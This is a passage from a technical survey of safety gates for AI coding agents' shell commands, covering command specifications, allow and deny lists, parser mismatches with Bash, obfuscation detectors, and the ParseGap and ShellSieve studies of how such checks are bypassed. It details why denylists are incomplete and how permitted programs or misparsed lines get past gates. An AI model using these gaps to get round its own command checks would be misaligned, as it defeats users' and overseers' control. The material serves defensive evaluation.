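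The classes describe whether PaSh can split up a command's work, which only partly overlaps with whether the command has an external side effect. A gate therefore could not simply allow the first three classes and refuse the fourth. The fourth class contains `rm`, which deletes files, but also `pwd`, which only prints the current folder. `cp` counts as pure under the rule that Lamprou and colleagues use, because it writes only to a path named in its arguments, but that path may be outside the workspace.

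Handwritten specifications also contain mistakes. PaSh's specifications marked `grep` as stateless in every case, but it is not stateless when an option makes it count matches. They also marked `ps`, which lists running processes, as stateless, and `cp` as side-effectful. Some of these errors did not matter for the scripts used to test PaSh, but another user might call the same program with different options and get a wrong result.

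Lamprou and colleagues built Caruca to write specifications automatically. A language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, first reads a program's manual and lists its options and argument types. Caruca then generates many calls to the program, pairs them with different arrangements of files, runs them in a sandbox, and records file-related system calls and changes to the disk. It derives the specification from these records and uses the language model's description of the program's syntax only to guide the tests. For `rm`, Caruca generates about 8.7 million combinations.

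Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands that earlier projects had specified by hand. These included all 52 from PaSh, though that comparison used the calls in PaSh's own tests and treated the two pure classes as one. The exception was Git, which needs a populated repository that Caruca did not generate.

To estimate coverage, Lamprou and colleagues collected 666,468 command calls from more than 49,000 scripts on GitHub. They report that Caruca covers 97.8 percent of these, but this figure depends on which calls count as equivalent:

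| Calls treated as equivalent | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Only identical calls | 10% |
| Also calls that differ in the order of options, in paths or in whole numbers | 18% |
| Also calls that differ in other text, but only for commands that print or filter text | 35% |
| Also calls that differ in other text, for all commands | 95% |
| Also calls with different numbers of arguments | 97.8% |

The increase from 35 to 95 percent is a doubtful measure of safety. As the researchers note, some programs run an argument as another command, so testing one string is weak evidence about another. Variation in the path matters less if the specification keeps the path as a parameter, which a gate would need to check the path's location.

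Automation replaces much of the human work with computing time. Two graduate students needed 80 person-hours to annotate the argument types of 120 commands by hand, or about 40 minutes per command, and their annotations covered syntax but not effects. Caruca's model got the syntax of 116 of the 120 commands completely right. With up to four options per call, the measured or projected running time was under an hour for 80 commands and more than a day for 24. Limiting calls to two options brought all but one command under a day.

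This work has to be repeated because programs change between versions, and Linux and macOS often have different programs under the same name. Rerunning Caruca is easier than repeating the work by hand, but a team would still have to find out which version is installed and match it to the right specification. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables or include symbolic links in its file model. Each program that exists in only one project, like `./summarize`, would need its own specification. A gate can avoid guessing by admitting only programs that have a specification, as in Li's design for a replacement gate.

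PaSh's developers also ran into the problem of missing state. *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* (Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, 2022) reports that expansion and changing files hampered analysis in advance, so the newer version of PaSh alternates between running a script and optimizing the next part. The value of NAME in the example would be known by the time PaSh optimized the part that uses it. A gate could use the same approach, but it would have to work inside the running shell, and earlier parts of the script would already have taken effect by the time it reached a prohibited command.

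### Network access and remote changes

All of these tools concentrate on files, and none predicts what a command will send over a network or change on a remote service. Smoosh's 40 operating-system calls concern processes, files and the parser. CoLiS relates two file trees, and SaSh's formulas can describe paths, input and output, text, and whether commands exist. PaSh's side-effectful class could include a program that uses the network, but the class would not distinguish a download from the deletion of a remote database.

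Caruca classifies a command as side-effectful if the command writes to a path not named in its arguments. It traces only file-related system calls, so it could misleadingly classify a program as pure when the program uploads its input and prints a receipt.

SaSh sometimes catches a remote or database problem indirectly. One script in its test set destroyed a MongoDB database because the programmer had used the wrong comment symbol, which stopped variables from being set properly. SaSh found all 18 bugs in the script by detecting misuse of the shell language. It had no model of the database, so it would not have detected a correctly written command that deleted the same data.

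Lamprou and colleagues designed Caruca to let others extend the set of system calls it traces. Adding network calls would show when a program opens a connection and to which address. For a download tool, the specification could then link that address to an argument. Remote changes would be much harder to specify. Caruca infers effects by running a command thousands or millions of times and comparing the disk before and after, but it cannot compare the state of someone else's server in this way, and running the tests against a real service could itself cause damage. A test server would help only if it behaved like the real one. The missing specification for Git is a particular problem here because pushing a branch is one of the most common ways a coding agent makes remote changes.

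Where static analysis is inconclusive, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues propose monitoring the script as it runs and stopping it before it takes a dangerous action. This avoids having to predict what `./summarize` will do.

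## Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

Most coding agents use a much simpler method than symbolic execution. Their gates compare a command's text with rules that a vendor, team or user has written. Each rule pairs a program name or text pattern with a verdict, so it needs no specification of the program and works as easily for `./summarize` as for `grep`. The gate's accuracy depends on how well the rule's author knew what the program can do.

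### Three lists and their order

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the gate refuses commands on a denylist, runs commands on an allowlist without review, and sends everything else to a reviewer, either the user or a language model. The gate checks the denylist first, so a command that matches both lists does not run.

Suppose a user writes two rules for Git, one that allows every Git command and one that forbids `git push`. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that always ask, then allow rules, and applies the first match. It therefore blocks the push regardless of the order of the two rules in the file. For the same reason, a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broader deny rule. Codex also blocks the push, because it applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's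 *Rules*.

Other agents could treat the same pair of rules differently. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the last matching rule wins, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*, so the push goes ahead if the broad allow rule comes second. Docker's agent software checks allow rules before ask rules, the reverse of Claude Code's order. In Google's agent Gemini CLI, each rule has a numeric priority, according to *Policy engine*. The same rules can therefore produce a different policy when a user copies them from one agent to another.

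The effect of a rule varies between agents too. For agents in Visual Studio Code, setting a command to "false" makes the editor ask for approval rather than block the command, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Agents also differ in how they handle commands that no user-written rule covers. OpenCode asks for approval when no rule matches, but its built-in policy begins with a rule that allows everything. If a user adds only deny rules, any command those rules miss runs without review.

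### Forms of matching

Rules match text in four usual ways:

| Form | Example | Commands it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | `npm test` | Only `npm test`, with nothing added |
| Prefix | `git log` | `git log` followed by any arguments |
| Wildcard | `cat *.env*` | `cat` followed by any text that contains ".env" |
| Regular expression | `\brm\b` | Any command that contains "rm" as a separate word |

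Broader forms save the author work but cover commands that the author may not have had in mind. As a deny rule, the regular expression in the table blocks deletions with `rm`, but also a harmless search for the letters "rm" in a text file.

Which commands a prefix rule matches depends on how the software defines a prefix. According to the *permissions.json reference* for Cursor, another coding tool, the entry `git` covers `git status` but not `gitk`, a different program. Codex compares separate arguments instead of characters, so a rule for three consecutive words does not match a command with an option between them.

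Rules meant to constrain arguments are harder to get right. Anthropic calls them fragile and gives the example of a rule meant to limit a download program to one website. The rule will not match if the same request has its options in a different order, uses another protocol or takes its address from a variable. Such a mismatch usually causes only an unnecessary prompt in an allow rule, but in a deny rule it can let the request through.

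When a shell line combines several commands, Claude Code runs it without asking for permission only if every command qualifies to run that way. It refuses the whole line if any command is forbidden.

### Recognizing network access by program name

*FailureMem* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that repairs bugs in JavaScript projects using both code and screenshots. The agent can explore the project through a shell while it writes a fix, and Ma and colleagues wrote rules to keep that access read-only. Their denylist includes four network tools (`curl`, `wget`, `ssh` and `scp`), package managers, Git commands that change or push history, programs that alter files, and commands that stop processes or gain administrative rights.

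A gate with this list recognizes network access by the program's name, which is an imperfect sign. Some uses of a listed program are harmless. For example, package managers can display the versions of installed packages without contacting anything, and Ma and colleagues mention checking dependency versions as one reason to give the agent a shell. But any unlisted program, including the bug-reproduction scripts they also mention, might open a connection.

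A rule for `curl` also treats a download of public documentation and an upload of source code alike.

Ma and colleagues also forbid output redirection, in which the shell itself writes a program's output to a file. This rule matches operators in the shell's grammar instead of program names. The grammar has only a few such operators, so whoever writes the rule can list them all, which they couldn't do for programs that write files. The ban doesn't stop programs from writing to files they open themselves, and it blocks harmless redirections, such as those that discard error messages.

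The gate also rejects background jobs and commands nested inside other commands, checks each part of a chain separately, and allows a pipe only if the receiving program cannot write. Ma and colleagues call the environment sandboxed, but the restrictions they describe are checks on the command text and limits on running time and output. They tested how well the agent repaired bugs but did not test how effective the rules were.

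### How each list fails

The weaknesses of the two kinds of list can be stated with three sets. Let *H* be all command lines that would have a prohibited effect on a particular machine, *D* those that the denylist matches and *A* those that the allowlist matches. If everything outside the denylist runs, the gate avoids over-allowing only when

*H* ⊆ *D*.

If only the allowlist runs without review, the condition is

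*A* ∩ *H* = ∅.

To meet the first condition, the author must know every program on the machine that can produce the effect, and *H* grows whenever someone installs another such program. To meet the second condition, the author needs to know only the programs on the list, but must know them thoroughly.

Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice than omissions from a denylist. A harmless program missing from an allowlist triggers a prompt the first time an agent tries to run it, so the user notices at once. A dangerous program missing from a denylist runs without a prompt, and the user may not notice the omission even then.

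Allowlists fail when a permitted program can do more than the list's author thought. Cursor's documentation gives a sample allowlist that includes `git`, `npm` and `make`. Under prefix matching, the `git` entry permits every push to a remote server, and the `make` entry permits whatever the project's Makefile contains, including both versions of the clean target that Wu and colleagues described. Allowlists that include the inspection tools Li tested fail in the same way, because those tools have options for writing files or starting programs.

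Vendors can prevent some of these errors. In Claude Code, a prefix rule for the search program `find` does not approve the options that delete files, write files or run other commands. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code does not restrict tools like environment runners in this way. These tools set up programs and settings and then run the rest of the line, so a broad allow rule for one of them permits any command that follows it.

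In the three-list arrangement, a command on neither the allowlist nor the denylist goes to a reviewer, so a gap in the denylist does not by itself let a command run. Chen and Lin still consider the denylist the most important part, because users approve most of the requests they see.

### How complete real denylists are

Chen and Lin first examined two lists. One is built into Claude Code's auto mode and names interpreters, shells and package-manager commands that run scripts. The list prevents a user's allow rules from approving these commands before the classifier reviews them. It omitted a standard utility that can also run arbitrary code, and Chen and Lin reported this to Anthropic. The other list came from an open-source project and had six rules to stop an agent from printing `.env` files, which hold settings and often passwords. Each rule named a common program for displaying or searching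 text, but other standard programs can print the same files.

To measure the problem more widely, they had to infer what a list's author wanted to stop. They assume the author meant to block an operation, such as printing a certain file, if the list blocks at least one command that performs it. The list is incomplete for that operation if another command on the machine performs it and matches no rule. An operation that no rule touches does not count against the list, because the author may not have wanted to stop it.

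The study covers seven file operations:

- printing a file's contents
- writing to a file
- creating a file
- deleting a file
- copying a file
- changing a file's permissions
- changing a file's owner or group

Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve that tests the programs on a standard Debian 13.5 system. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads each program's documentation and proposes arguments that would make the program perform one of the operations without help from other programs. ShellSieve then runs the command in a sandbox and checks for the effect. To test for reading, it puts a random marker in a file and looks for the marker in the program's output. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and can revise its proposal up to five times. ShellSieve uses the same procedure to determine which operations each denylist blocks, then looks for commands that perform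 those operations but match no rule. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use.

ShellSieve was applied to 1,709 denylists from GitHub, which contained 13,332 rules in total. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code (a random sample from more than 24,000 projects), 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. Among the lists that blocked a given operation, 69.0 to 98.6 percent blocked it incompletely, depending on the operation.

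Chen and Lin also grouped the projects by popularity and by agent. The rate was at least 44.4 percent in every popularity group and at least 46.2 percent in every agent group. The most popular projects, those with 1,000 or more GitHub stars, had the lowest rates for four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from them. About 95 percent of the lists came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, so the results mostly describe small projects.

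#### Why authors overlook commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. The first was that denylist authors do not know the commands they leave out. Using Debian's statistics on how many people install each package, they found that less popular commands were more likely to get past a denylist, though popularity made almost no difference for deletion. They take this as support for the first explanation, but an author might also know a rare command and think it not worth a rule.

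The second explanation was that list authors deliberately leave out versatile programs because agents need them for harmless work. The 35 programs that could perform more than one of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 programs that could perform only one (*p* = 0.006). Chen and Lin count this as confirmation too. But they added up the results across all seven operations, so a program that could perform more operations had more chances to get past a list, which could produce the difference even if no author left anything out on purpose.

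The third explanation was that a program's apparent purpose hides its ability to perform the operation. Chen and Lin tested this with TLDR pages, short community-written summaries of each command's common uses. Among commands whose summary mentioned an operation, 40.1 percent were confirmed ways to bypass a list, compared with 5.7 percent of the others, so Chen and Lin reject this explanation. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because many programs whose summaries do not mention an operation cannot perform it at all. A stronger test would compare only programs that can.

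#### The cost of completing a list

The table shows how many more commands a list's author would have to forbid to block each operation completely on the test system.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print contents | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
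| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Closing every gap in a list took 180 additions on average and 603 at most. A complete denylist looks easy to write only for changing permissions, at least on this system. Forbidding all the additional commands that can read files would leave the agent with few ways to look at code in the shell. More selective rules would have to recognize protected files in the commands' arguments, which raises the problems that Anthropic describes.

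The numbers of overlooked commands are lower bounds. ShellSieve confirmed each one by running it, but the model may have failed to propose others, and a developer's machine usually has more software than a fresh Debian system. The percentages of incomplete lists are less certain because they also depend on inferring what each list's author wanted to block. For example, Chen and Lin classify a list that forbids code execution as one that aims to block several file operations. Such a list can then count as incomplete because it omits an ordinary program that creates files, even if its author never wanted to prevent file creation.

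Chen and Lin excluded network operations because testing them would have required simulated servers, so the study provides no error rate for denylists of network tools like the one in FailureMem. These denylists probably have the same weakness, because many kinds of program can open a connection, but the results for files don't show how large it is.

### The case for lists

Checking a command against a list is fast because the gate only has to parse the command and compare it with patterns, without calling a language model or doing a trial run. The same text and rules always produce the same verdict. The rules also apply whatever the model has decided to do. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) contrasts them on this point with instructions in a project file, which are only advisory.

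Lists are also easy to inspect. A team can keep its rules in the project's repository and review changes to them as it would review code. Codex lets users attach to each rule a reason and examples of commands that should and should not match, and it checks the examples when it loads the file. It also has a command that shows which rules apply to a proposed command and the resulting verdict. Being easy to inspect can also help an attacker. Chen and Lin assume that the attacker has read the denylist, since it is often in a public repository.

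Even a short denylist can be useful against honest mistakes, because the agent will usually write its command in the ordinary way. *Tool Permissions*, from the maker of the code editor Zed, describes a few built-in rules that no setting can override. They block recursive deletion of the whole file system, the home directory, the current directory or its parent, whatever the order of the command's options. Hardly any legitimate task needs these commands, so the rules cause few false alarms. But they would not have caught the bug in Steam's updater, because that delete command was inside a script and took its target from a variable.

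Lists help less against overreach, since an agent whose command is refused may look for another way to reach its goal. When a rule forbids a command, OpenAI advises naming an alternative in the rule's stated reason, which Codex may include in its rejection message. This gives the agent an acceptable option but doesn't block the others.

A restrictive list can also allow an agent enough commands for a narrow task. When Ma and colleagues added their read-only shell to a basic version of their system, the share of bugs the system fixed rose from 28.6 to 30.2 percent. This modest gain suggests that a shell can be useful even without network tools or the ability to change files.

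### What vendors promise

Vendors generally promise in their documentation that the software will enforce a rule when it matches, but not that the rule will match every way of producing an effect. Anthropic states that a deny rule at any level of Claude Code's settings overrides allow rules at every other level, and that users cannot override the rules their organization manages. However, on a machine with neither managed settings nor an organization's login, an extension the user has installed can approve an action that a deny rule blocks.

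Anthropic says that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". To restrict network access, it suggests forbidding the common network tools and giving the agent a separate web-fetching tool limited to named domains. Where the restriction must hold, it advises also using the sandbox's list of permitted destinations.

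Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". It warns that the editor may miss some commands in a line and that its detection of file writes is limited. In some sessions, the software approves commands that it classifies as read-only, or that run in a sandbox, before it checks the user's rules, so a rule that requires approval has no effect on them. Cursor says that its allowlists are "not a security guarantee".

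In Codex, the rules, which OpenAI still marks as experimental, control which commands may run outside the sandbox. An allow rule removes the operating system's limits as well as the approval prompt, so an overly broad rule can do more damage than it would in an agent that keeps permitted commands inside a sandbox.

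## When the checker and the shell read a command differently

Before a gate can apply its lists, the checker has to work out which commands a line contains. The shell works this out again when it runs the line. If the two readings differ, the gate may approve one command while the shell runs another.

### From a line of text to running programs

The following line searches a folder of notes for a word, sorts the lines it finds and saves them:

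```
grep -n "$WORD" notes/*.txt | sort > found.txt
```

The shell first splits the text into words and operators, then groups these into commands. Here the vertical bar separates two simple commands, `grep` and `sort`. Inside quotation marks, the bar would be an ordinary character. The meaning of a word also depends on its position. In *The Bourne-Again Shell*, Chet Ramey, who maintains Bash, gives this valid line as an example:

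```
for for in for; do for=for; done; echo $for
```

It prints the word "for". The same three letters serve as a keyword, as the name of a variable and as ordinary text.

While reading the words, the shell also replaces aliases, short names for longer text, such as `ll` for `ls -l`. According to GNU's *6.6 Aliases*, the longer text can contain any shell input, including operators, so one word may turn into several commands. Bash replaces aliases when it reads a line, before running it, so a definition affects only later lines. By default, Bash ignores aliases when it isn't running interactively, as when software starts a new shell to run one command. Most of the eight agents that Li studied start a shell this way, but Roo Code sends commands to the shell in its terminal, where a user's aliases may be active.

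Next, the shell replaces parts of the text with their values. According to GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, Bash first writes out any lists in braces, then fills in home-directory abbreviations, variables, arithmetic and the output of nested commands. It then splits the results into words, replaces filename patterns with the names of matching files, and finally removes the quotation marks.

If WORD contains "to do", the quotation marks in the first example make `grep` search for the whole phrase. Without them, `grep` would search for "to" and treat "do" as the name of a file. The shell might expand the pattern `notes/*.txt` to `notes/april.txt notes/may.txt`.

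A nested command runs during expansion. In `echo "Today is $(date)"`, the shell runs `date` and inserts its output before running `echo`. Replacing the double quotation marks with single ones would prevent this. Expansion can also supply the name of the program. For example, `$EDITOR notes.txt` opens a file in the user's chosen editor, which the command's text doesn't identify.

The shell then opens `found.txt`, normally emptying the file if it already exists, and redirects the output of `sort` to it. Since `sort` does not receive the file's name as an argument, a checker that looked only at the program and its arguments would miss this write.

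Finally, the shell looks up each command name. Under the POSIX standard, a function (a group of commands the user has named) takes priority over a program file with the same name. The shell then runs `grep` and `sort` at the same time, while the pipe carries text from one to the other. A gate has to consider this connection as well as the two commands, because a program that reads files and a program that sends data may each be acceptable alone, but not when the output of the first goes into the second.

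Under the standard, the shell also runs each complete command before it reads the next. An earlier line can therefore change how the shell interprets a later one, and a checker that parses all the text in advance may miss this change.

### What a checker sees

A raw-text matcher searches the line for certain characters or names. A tokenizer splits it into words and operators. A full parser builds a tree of commands, including nested ones. The table compares typical versions of each on harmless lines.

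| Line | Raw-text matcher | Tokenizer | Full parser | Result in the shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls \| wc -l` | A line that starts with `ls` | Three words and an operator | Two commands joined by a pipe | Counts the files in a folder |
| `echo "a > b"` | A line with `>`, the sign for writing to a file | `echo` and one quoted word | One command, no redirection | Prints "a > b" |
| `echo "Today is $(date)"` | A line that starts with `echo` | `echo` and one quoted word | `echo`, with `date` nested inside it | Runs `date`, then prints the sentence |
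| `$EDITOR notes.txt` | A line with no known program | Two words | A command named by a variable | Opens the user's editor |

The raw-text matcher wrongly flags the quoted `>` and misses `wc` and `date`. The full parser gets the first three lines right, but on the last it can determine only that the program is unknown, because the variable's value is part of the state σ. Predicting the output of a nested command can be harder still, because the checker might have to run it.

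A cautious checker can escalate every line it cannot resolve in advance. Codex's checker is stricter and accepts only lines made up of plain words joined by four kinds of operator. This avoids many differences between how the checker and the shell read a command, but the checker also escalates many harmless commands that use other features.

It is also hard to write a parser that always agrees with Bash. Ramey recalls the programmer Tom Duff's remark that nobody really knows the grammar of the Bourne shell, on which Bash is modeled. The POSIX standards group eventually published a grammar, but it depends heavily on context, and members were still debating obscure quoting rules 20 years after the first version. In Bash, the code that finds the end of a nested command duplicates much of the code that reads words, and Ramey writes that it took a while to get right.

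### Obfuscated command lines

Obfuscation is the deliberate use of these steps to hide a command's meaning. The shell must decode, join or replace parts of the text to produce the real command, so a rule written for the usual form does not match. This is mainly a concern under prompt injection, since an agent that makes an honest mistake has little reason to write commands this way.

A gate can treat signs of obfuscation as suspicious in themselves. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that looks for unusual encoding and quoting, among other signs, and asks the user when it finds enough of them. But ordinary commands have many of the same features. For example, nested commands are on ClawGuard's list and are common in everyday scripts.

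Outrata, Polak and Kopp (2024), in *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models*, measured how common false alarms are in practice. The Cisco researchers had about 350 million records of Windows commands from roughly 1,000 private networks, covering five programs, including PowerShell. They trained a small language model on 540,000 ordinary commands, 52,500 commands they had obfuscated with public tools, and 1,500 obfuscated commands from real incidents.

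On a test set built from the same kinds of data, the model found more than 99.9 percent of the obfuscated commands, and more than 99.9 percent of its alarms were correct. It then raised 769 alarms on 24 million new commands recorded over three days. Of these, 38 were for malicious obfuscated commands, 148 for harmless obfuscated commands and 583 for commands that were not obfuscated. Only about 5 percent of the alarms were useful to a security analyst. The model wrongly flagged one command in 41,000, but these mistakes outnumbered the malicious commands it found by 15 to 1.

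Further training on about 1,700 examples, most of which Outrata and colleagues had labeled by hand, helped a lot. Over four more days, 64 of the model's 91 alarms (70 percent) were for malicious commands. The researchers checked only the commands the model flagged, so the number of malicious commands it missed is unknown.

*SENTINEL* (2026) presents a detector for Windows attacks that misuse programs already on the machine. At a setting that flags one harmless command in 1,000, the detector caught 81.8 percent of attacks, compared with 69.7 percent for the language model BERT. *SENTINEL* attributes the gain to a component that reads individual characters, because obfuscation breaks up the larger units of text that BERT reads.

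The Windows results may not apply to Bash, which has different rules for quoting and expansion. Outrata and colleagues left Unix-like systems to future work, and *SENTINEL* reports that no comparably detailed set of labeled attacks exists for Linux.

#### Normalizing text before judging it

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a checker designed for agents' shell commands on Linux. It first rewrites the command into a simpler form by removing wrappers, standardizing the quoting and decoding some encoded text. It does this without running anything and keeps the original text for comparison. It then parses the result and calculates a score between 0 and 1:

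score = 0.3 × *program* + 0.3 × *path* + 0.3 × *pattern* + 0.1 × *structure*

The first term reflects what the named program does, the second which files it touches, the third whether the command matches a known dangerous pattern, and the fourth whether its grammar is suspicious. CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and refuses those that score 0.35 or more. It refuses some of the commands in between and sends the rest to a language model. It also refuses commands that it cannot parse if they contain signs of high risk.

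Liu and colleagues applied five obfuscation techniques to 50 dangerous commands, which gave 250 test cases. A set of 22 text patterns caught 39 percent of them, CARE caught about 90 percent, and a language model acting alone caught 98 percent. The methods that caught more also raised more false alarms. On an equal number of harmless commands, the text patterns flagged 0.4 percent, CARE 11.6 percent, and the language model 25.2 percent.

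The false-alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless commands are in the test. On the main test of 549 commands, CARE flagged only 0.9 percent of the harmless ones. The obfuscation test drew its harmless commands from a pool of 547, 170 of which were included because they looked dangerous. A gate's false-alarm rate in daily use would depend on how often an agent writes harmless commands that look dangerous.

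A small change in the threshold for allowing a command also has a large effect. At a threshold of 0.15, CARE without the language model caught 75.9 percent of dangerous commands on the main test and flagged 1.8 percent of harmless ones. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.10, it caught 96.8 percent but flagged 23.1 percent.

The researchers also removed parts of CARE one at a time. Removing its analysis of grammar lowered detection on the main test only from 75.9 to 73.2 percent, while removing its knowledge of what programs do lowered it to 42.3 percent. The result suggests that a checker can parse a command correctly and still misclassify it, though grammar may matter more when commands are obfuscated.

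### Comparing verdicts with effects

Li's ParseGap separates these two kinds of error. It gives a command to an agent's unmodified checker and records the verdict. It also runs the command in Bash 5.2, inside an isolated container that it resets before each run. Monitors record which programs start and which files change in the workspace and in certain folders outside it. ParseGap counts a violation if the checker allowed the command but the recorded effects break the policy.

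Li assembled six sets of attack cases, for instance by replaying public vulnerability reports, combining elements of the shell's grammar and generating random variations. Li kept only the 4,174 cases that broke a read-only policy in Bash. This method does not depend on anyone's opinion of what a command's text means, and it excludes commands that look dangerous but do nothing.

The policy allowed 18 programs for inspecting files and other data, six Git commands that normally only read, and limited use of two other tools. It prohibited commands from making any lasting change to files or starting any program not on the list.

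The containers had no network connection, so ParseGap could record that an unlisted network program had started, but not what the program would have sent or changed on a remote service. Li also left out commands that read private files without changing anything. The results therefore concern local side effects, and the error rates for network access could be quite different.

Li's study covers the November 2026 versions of eight agents with open code. It leaves out closed products whose terms forbid automated testing. Cline's checker uses text patterns and tokens, and Roo Code's uses a tokenizer. The other six use full parsers, five of them based on the same open-source family.

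To find out how often such gates fail in practice, Li also counted public security advisories about ways to bypass shell approval. Between July 2025 and October 2026 there were 171, including 58 for ten mainstream coding agents and 113 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. These counts show that the problem is widespread, but they are not failure rates, because a product that attracts more scrutiny usually has more advisories.

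### Misread commands and misjudged programs

Li traced the checkers' errors to 17 causes. Seven were differences in how a checker and Bash parse a command. Five were gaps in how checkers handle a program's arguments, environment variables or redirection. Of the remaining five, one was a fault in rule order, two were faults in Codex's sandboxing and its classifier of dangerous commands, and two were default settings that let commands run without review when no one is present.

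When a checker misreads a command line, it applies its rules to the wrong words or misses a command entirely. A defect in a shared parser made two agents' checkers miss a second command, so their rules against it had no effect. Sharing a parser saves vendors from writing their own, but one mistake can then affect several products. Li reported the newly found defects to the vendors and maintainers on November 22, 2026, and withheld the details to give them time to make repairs.

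In the second kind of error, the checker and Bash interpret the command the same way, but the program does more than the checker accounts for. Li's 55 inspection-tool cases are of this kind. All use programs on the allowlist, and in 18 cases the permitted program starts another one. The table shows each checker's results on these cases and on 405 combinations of shell grammar.

| Agent | Type of checker | Grammar cases allowed | Correctly read cases allowed (of 55) |
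|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | Tokenizer | 55.8% | 41 |
| Cline | Text patterns and tokens | 44.0% | 44 |
| Qwen Code | Full parser | 54.6% | 47 |
| Gemini CLI | Full parser | 4.0% | 41 |
| OpenCode | Full parser | 3.7% | 41 |
| Continue | Full parser | 3.7% | 9 |
| Codex | Full parser | 3.0% | 39 |
| Mistral Vibe | Full parser | 1.5% | 20 |

Five of the six agents with full parsers did far better on the grammar cases than the two with simpler checkers. The exception, Qwen Code, had a fault outside the parser. Its checker could correctly mark a line as needing approval, but a later step let a user's allow rule override that result. The comparison cannot isolate the parser's effect because it covers only eight agents, which also differ in their rules.

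Full parsers made much less difference to the 55 cases that the checkers read correctly. Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Codex allowed about as many of these as the simpler checkers did. Mistral Vibe has hand-written safeguards for 15 programs and checks file paths, yet it allowed 20. Continue did best but still allowed 9. ShellPlan, Li's proposed replacement gate, allowed 32 before Li added specifications of what each program may do.

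Li also tested whether these gaps matter when a language model operates the complete agent. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were each tested in 33 trials across seven agents whose settings restricted commands. The prohibited effect occurred in 32 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 with DeepSeek. In six of DeepSeek's other nine trials, the effect did not occur because the model declined to run any command, not because the gate blocked one. Because Li directly asked the models to run commands that exposed known gaps, the trials confirm that the gaps exist in the finished products but do not measure how often an agent would encounter them.

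### Allowlist and denylist settings

ParseGap also compared three ways of configuring the checkers: the allowlist for reading described above, a shorter allowlist with some deny rules, and a setup that relied mainly on a denylist and broadly permitted other commands. The table gives the share of 968 attack cases that each checker allowed.

| Agent | Allowlist | Short allowlist and deny rules | Mainly denylist |
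|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 45.0% | 70.4% |
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 42.5% | 87.0% |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 8.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 3.4% | 22.3% |
| Codex | 2.1% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 0.6% | 7.4% |

For these six agents, the third setting let through 1.5 to 8 times as many attacks as the first. Cline allowed 42.7 percent of attacks in all three settings and Continue allowed 2.5 percent, apparently because the tests used their built-in checks instead of configurable lists.

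The comparison is somewhat unfair to denylists. Li used the same cases in every setting and defined violations by the first, read-only policy, although the third setting deliberately permits more. In OpenCode, for example, it permits everything that no deny rule forbids. Part of the increase therefore comes from a looser policy rather than mistakes in applying it. The direction of the change still agrees with Chen and Lin's finding that most real denylists are incomplete.

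The rates were only slightly lower in the second setting than in the first. Adding deny rules to an allowlist helps little when the checker fails to detect the forbidden command or when a permitted program produces the effect itself.

### The trade-off on ordinary commands

Li also tested the read-only policy on the ordinary commands from the earlier comparison of Codex and Cline. Of these, 161 only read and 316 did something else. The 316 were not malicious, but a checker enforcing this policy should not have let them run without asking.

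| Agent | Read-only commands escalated | Other commands wrongly allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 1.9% | 53 |
| Roo Code | 2.5% | 12 |
| OpenCode | 2.5% | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.7% | 39 |
| Continue | 11.2% | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.4% | 2 |
| Codex | 23.0% | 2 |

The four checkers that escalated less than 4 percent of the read-only commands wrongly allowed between 12 and 53 commands that were not read-only. Mistral Vibe and Codex each wrongly allowed only two, but escalated about one in five read-only commands. The table omits Cline, which Li did not test under the common policy.

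Roo Code had fewer escalations and fewer wrong approvals than Continue, but it allowed 55.8 percent of the grammar cases, against Continue's 3.7 percent. A user worried mainly about honest mistakes might reasonably prefer Roo Code's results, while a user whose agent reads untrusted text would have more reason to prefer Continue's. Seeing this tradeoff requires testing both ordinary commands and attacks.

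The rates also changed when Li replayed 60 recorded sessions in which agents had worked on real software projects. Continue escalated 68 percent of the read-only steps in these sessions, compared with 11 percent in the earlier test. Codex escalated 27 percent of the read-only steps in the 48 sessions from one benchmark, closer to its earlier rate. An escalation rate measured on a general collection of commands may therefore poorly predict how often a particular agent will interrupt its user.

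Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each allowed roughly 350 commands from these sessions, of which nine, or about 2.6 percent, changed a file. Five were minor exceptions, such as Git refreshing its index. In the other four, a text-processing tool on the allowlist edited a file in place. The agent issued these commands in the course of its work, and nobody had planted or disguised them.

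## Running only commands with a complete specification

In the recorded sessions, a text-processing tool edited files without review because its name was on the allowlist. A stricter gate can apply default-deny to the command language itself, approving particular uses of a program instead of the whole program. It accepts a small part of the shell's grammar, checks every program and option against a list of permitted forms, and escalates everything else.

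An allowlist of program names also escalates any program it doesn't list, but it usually permits any arguments to the programs it does list. A complete specification escalates unfamiliar options too, so its author needs to know only what the permitted forms do, not everything the program can do.

### Describing the permitted forms

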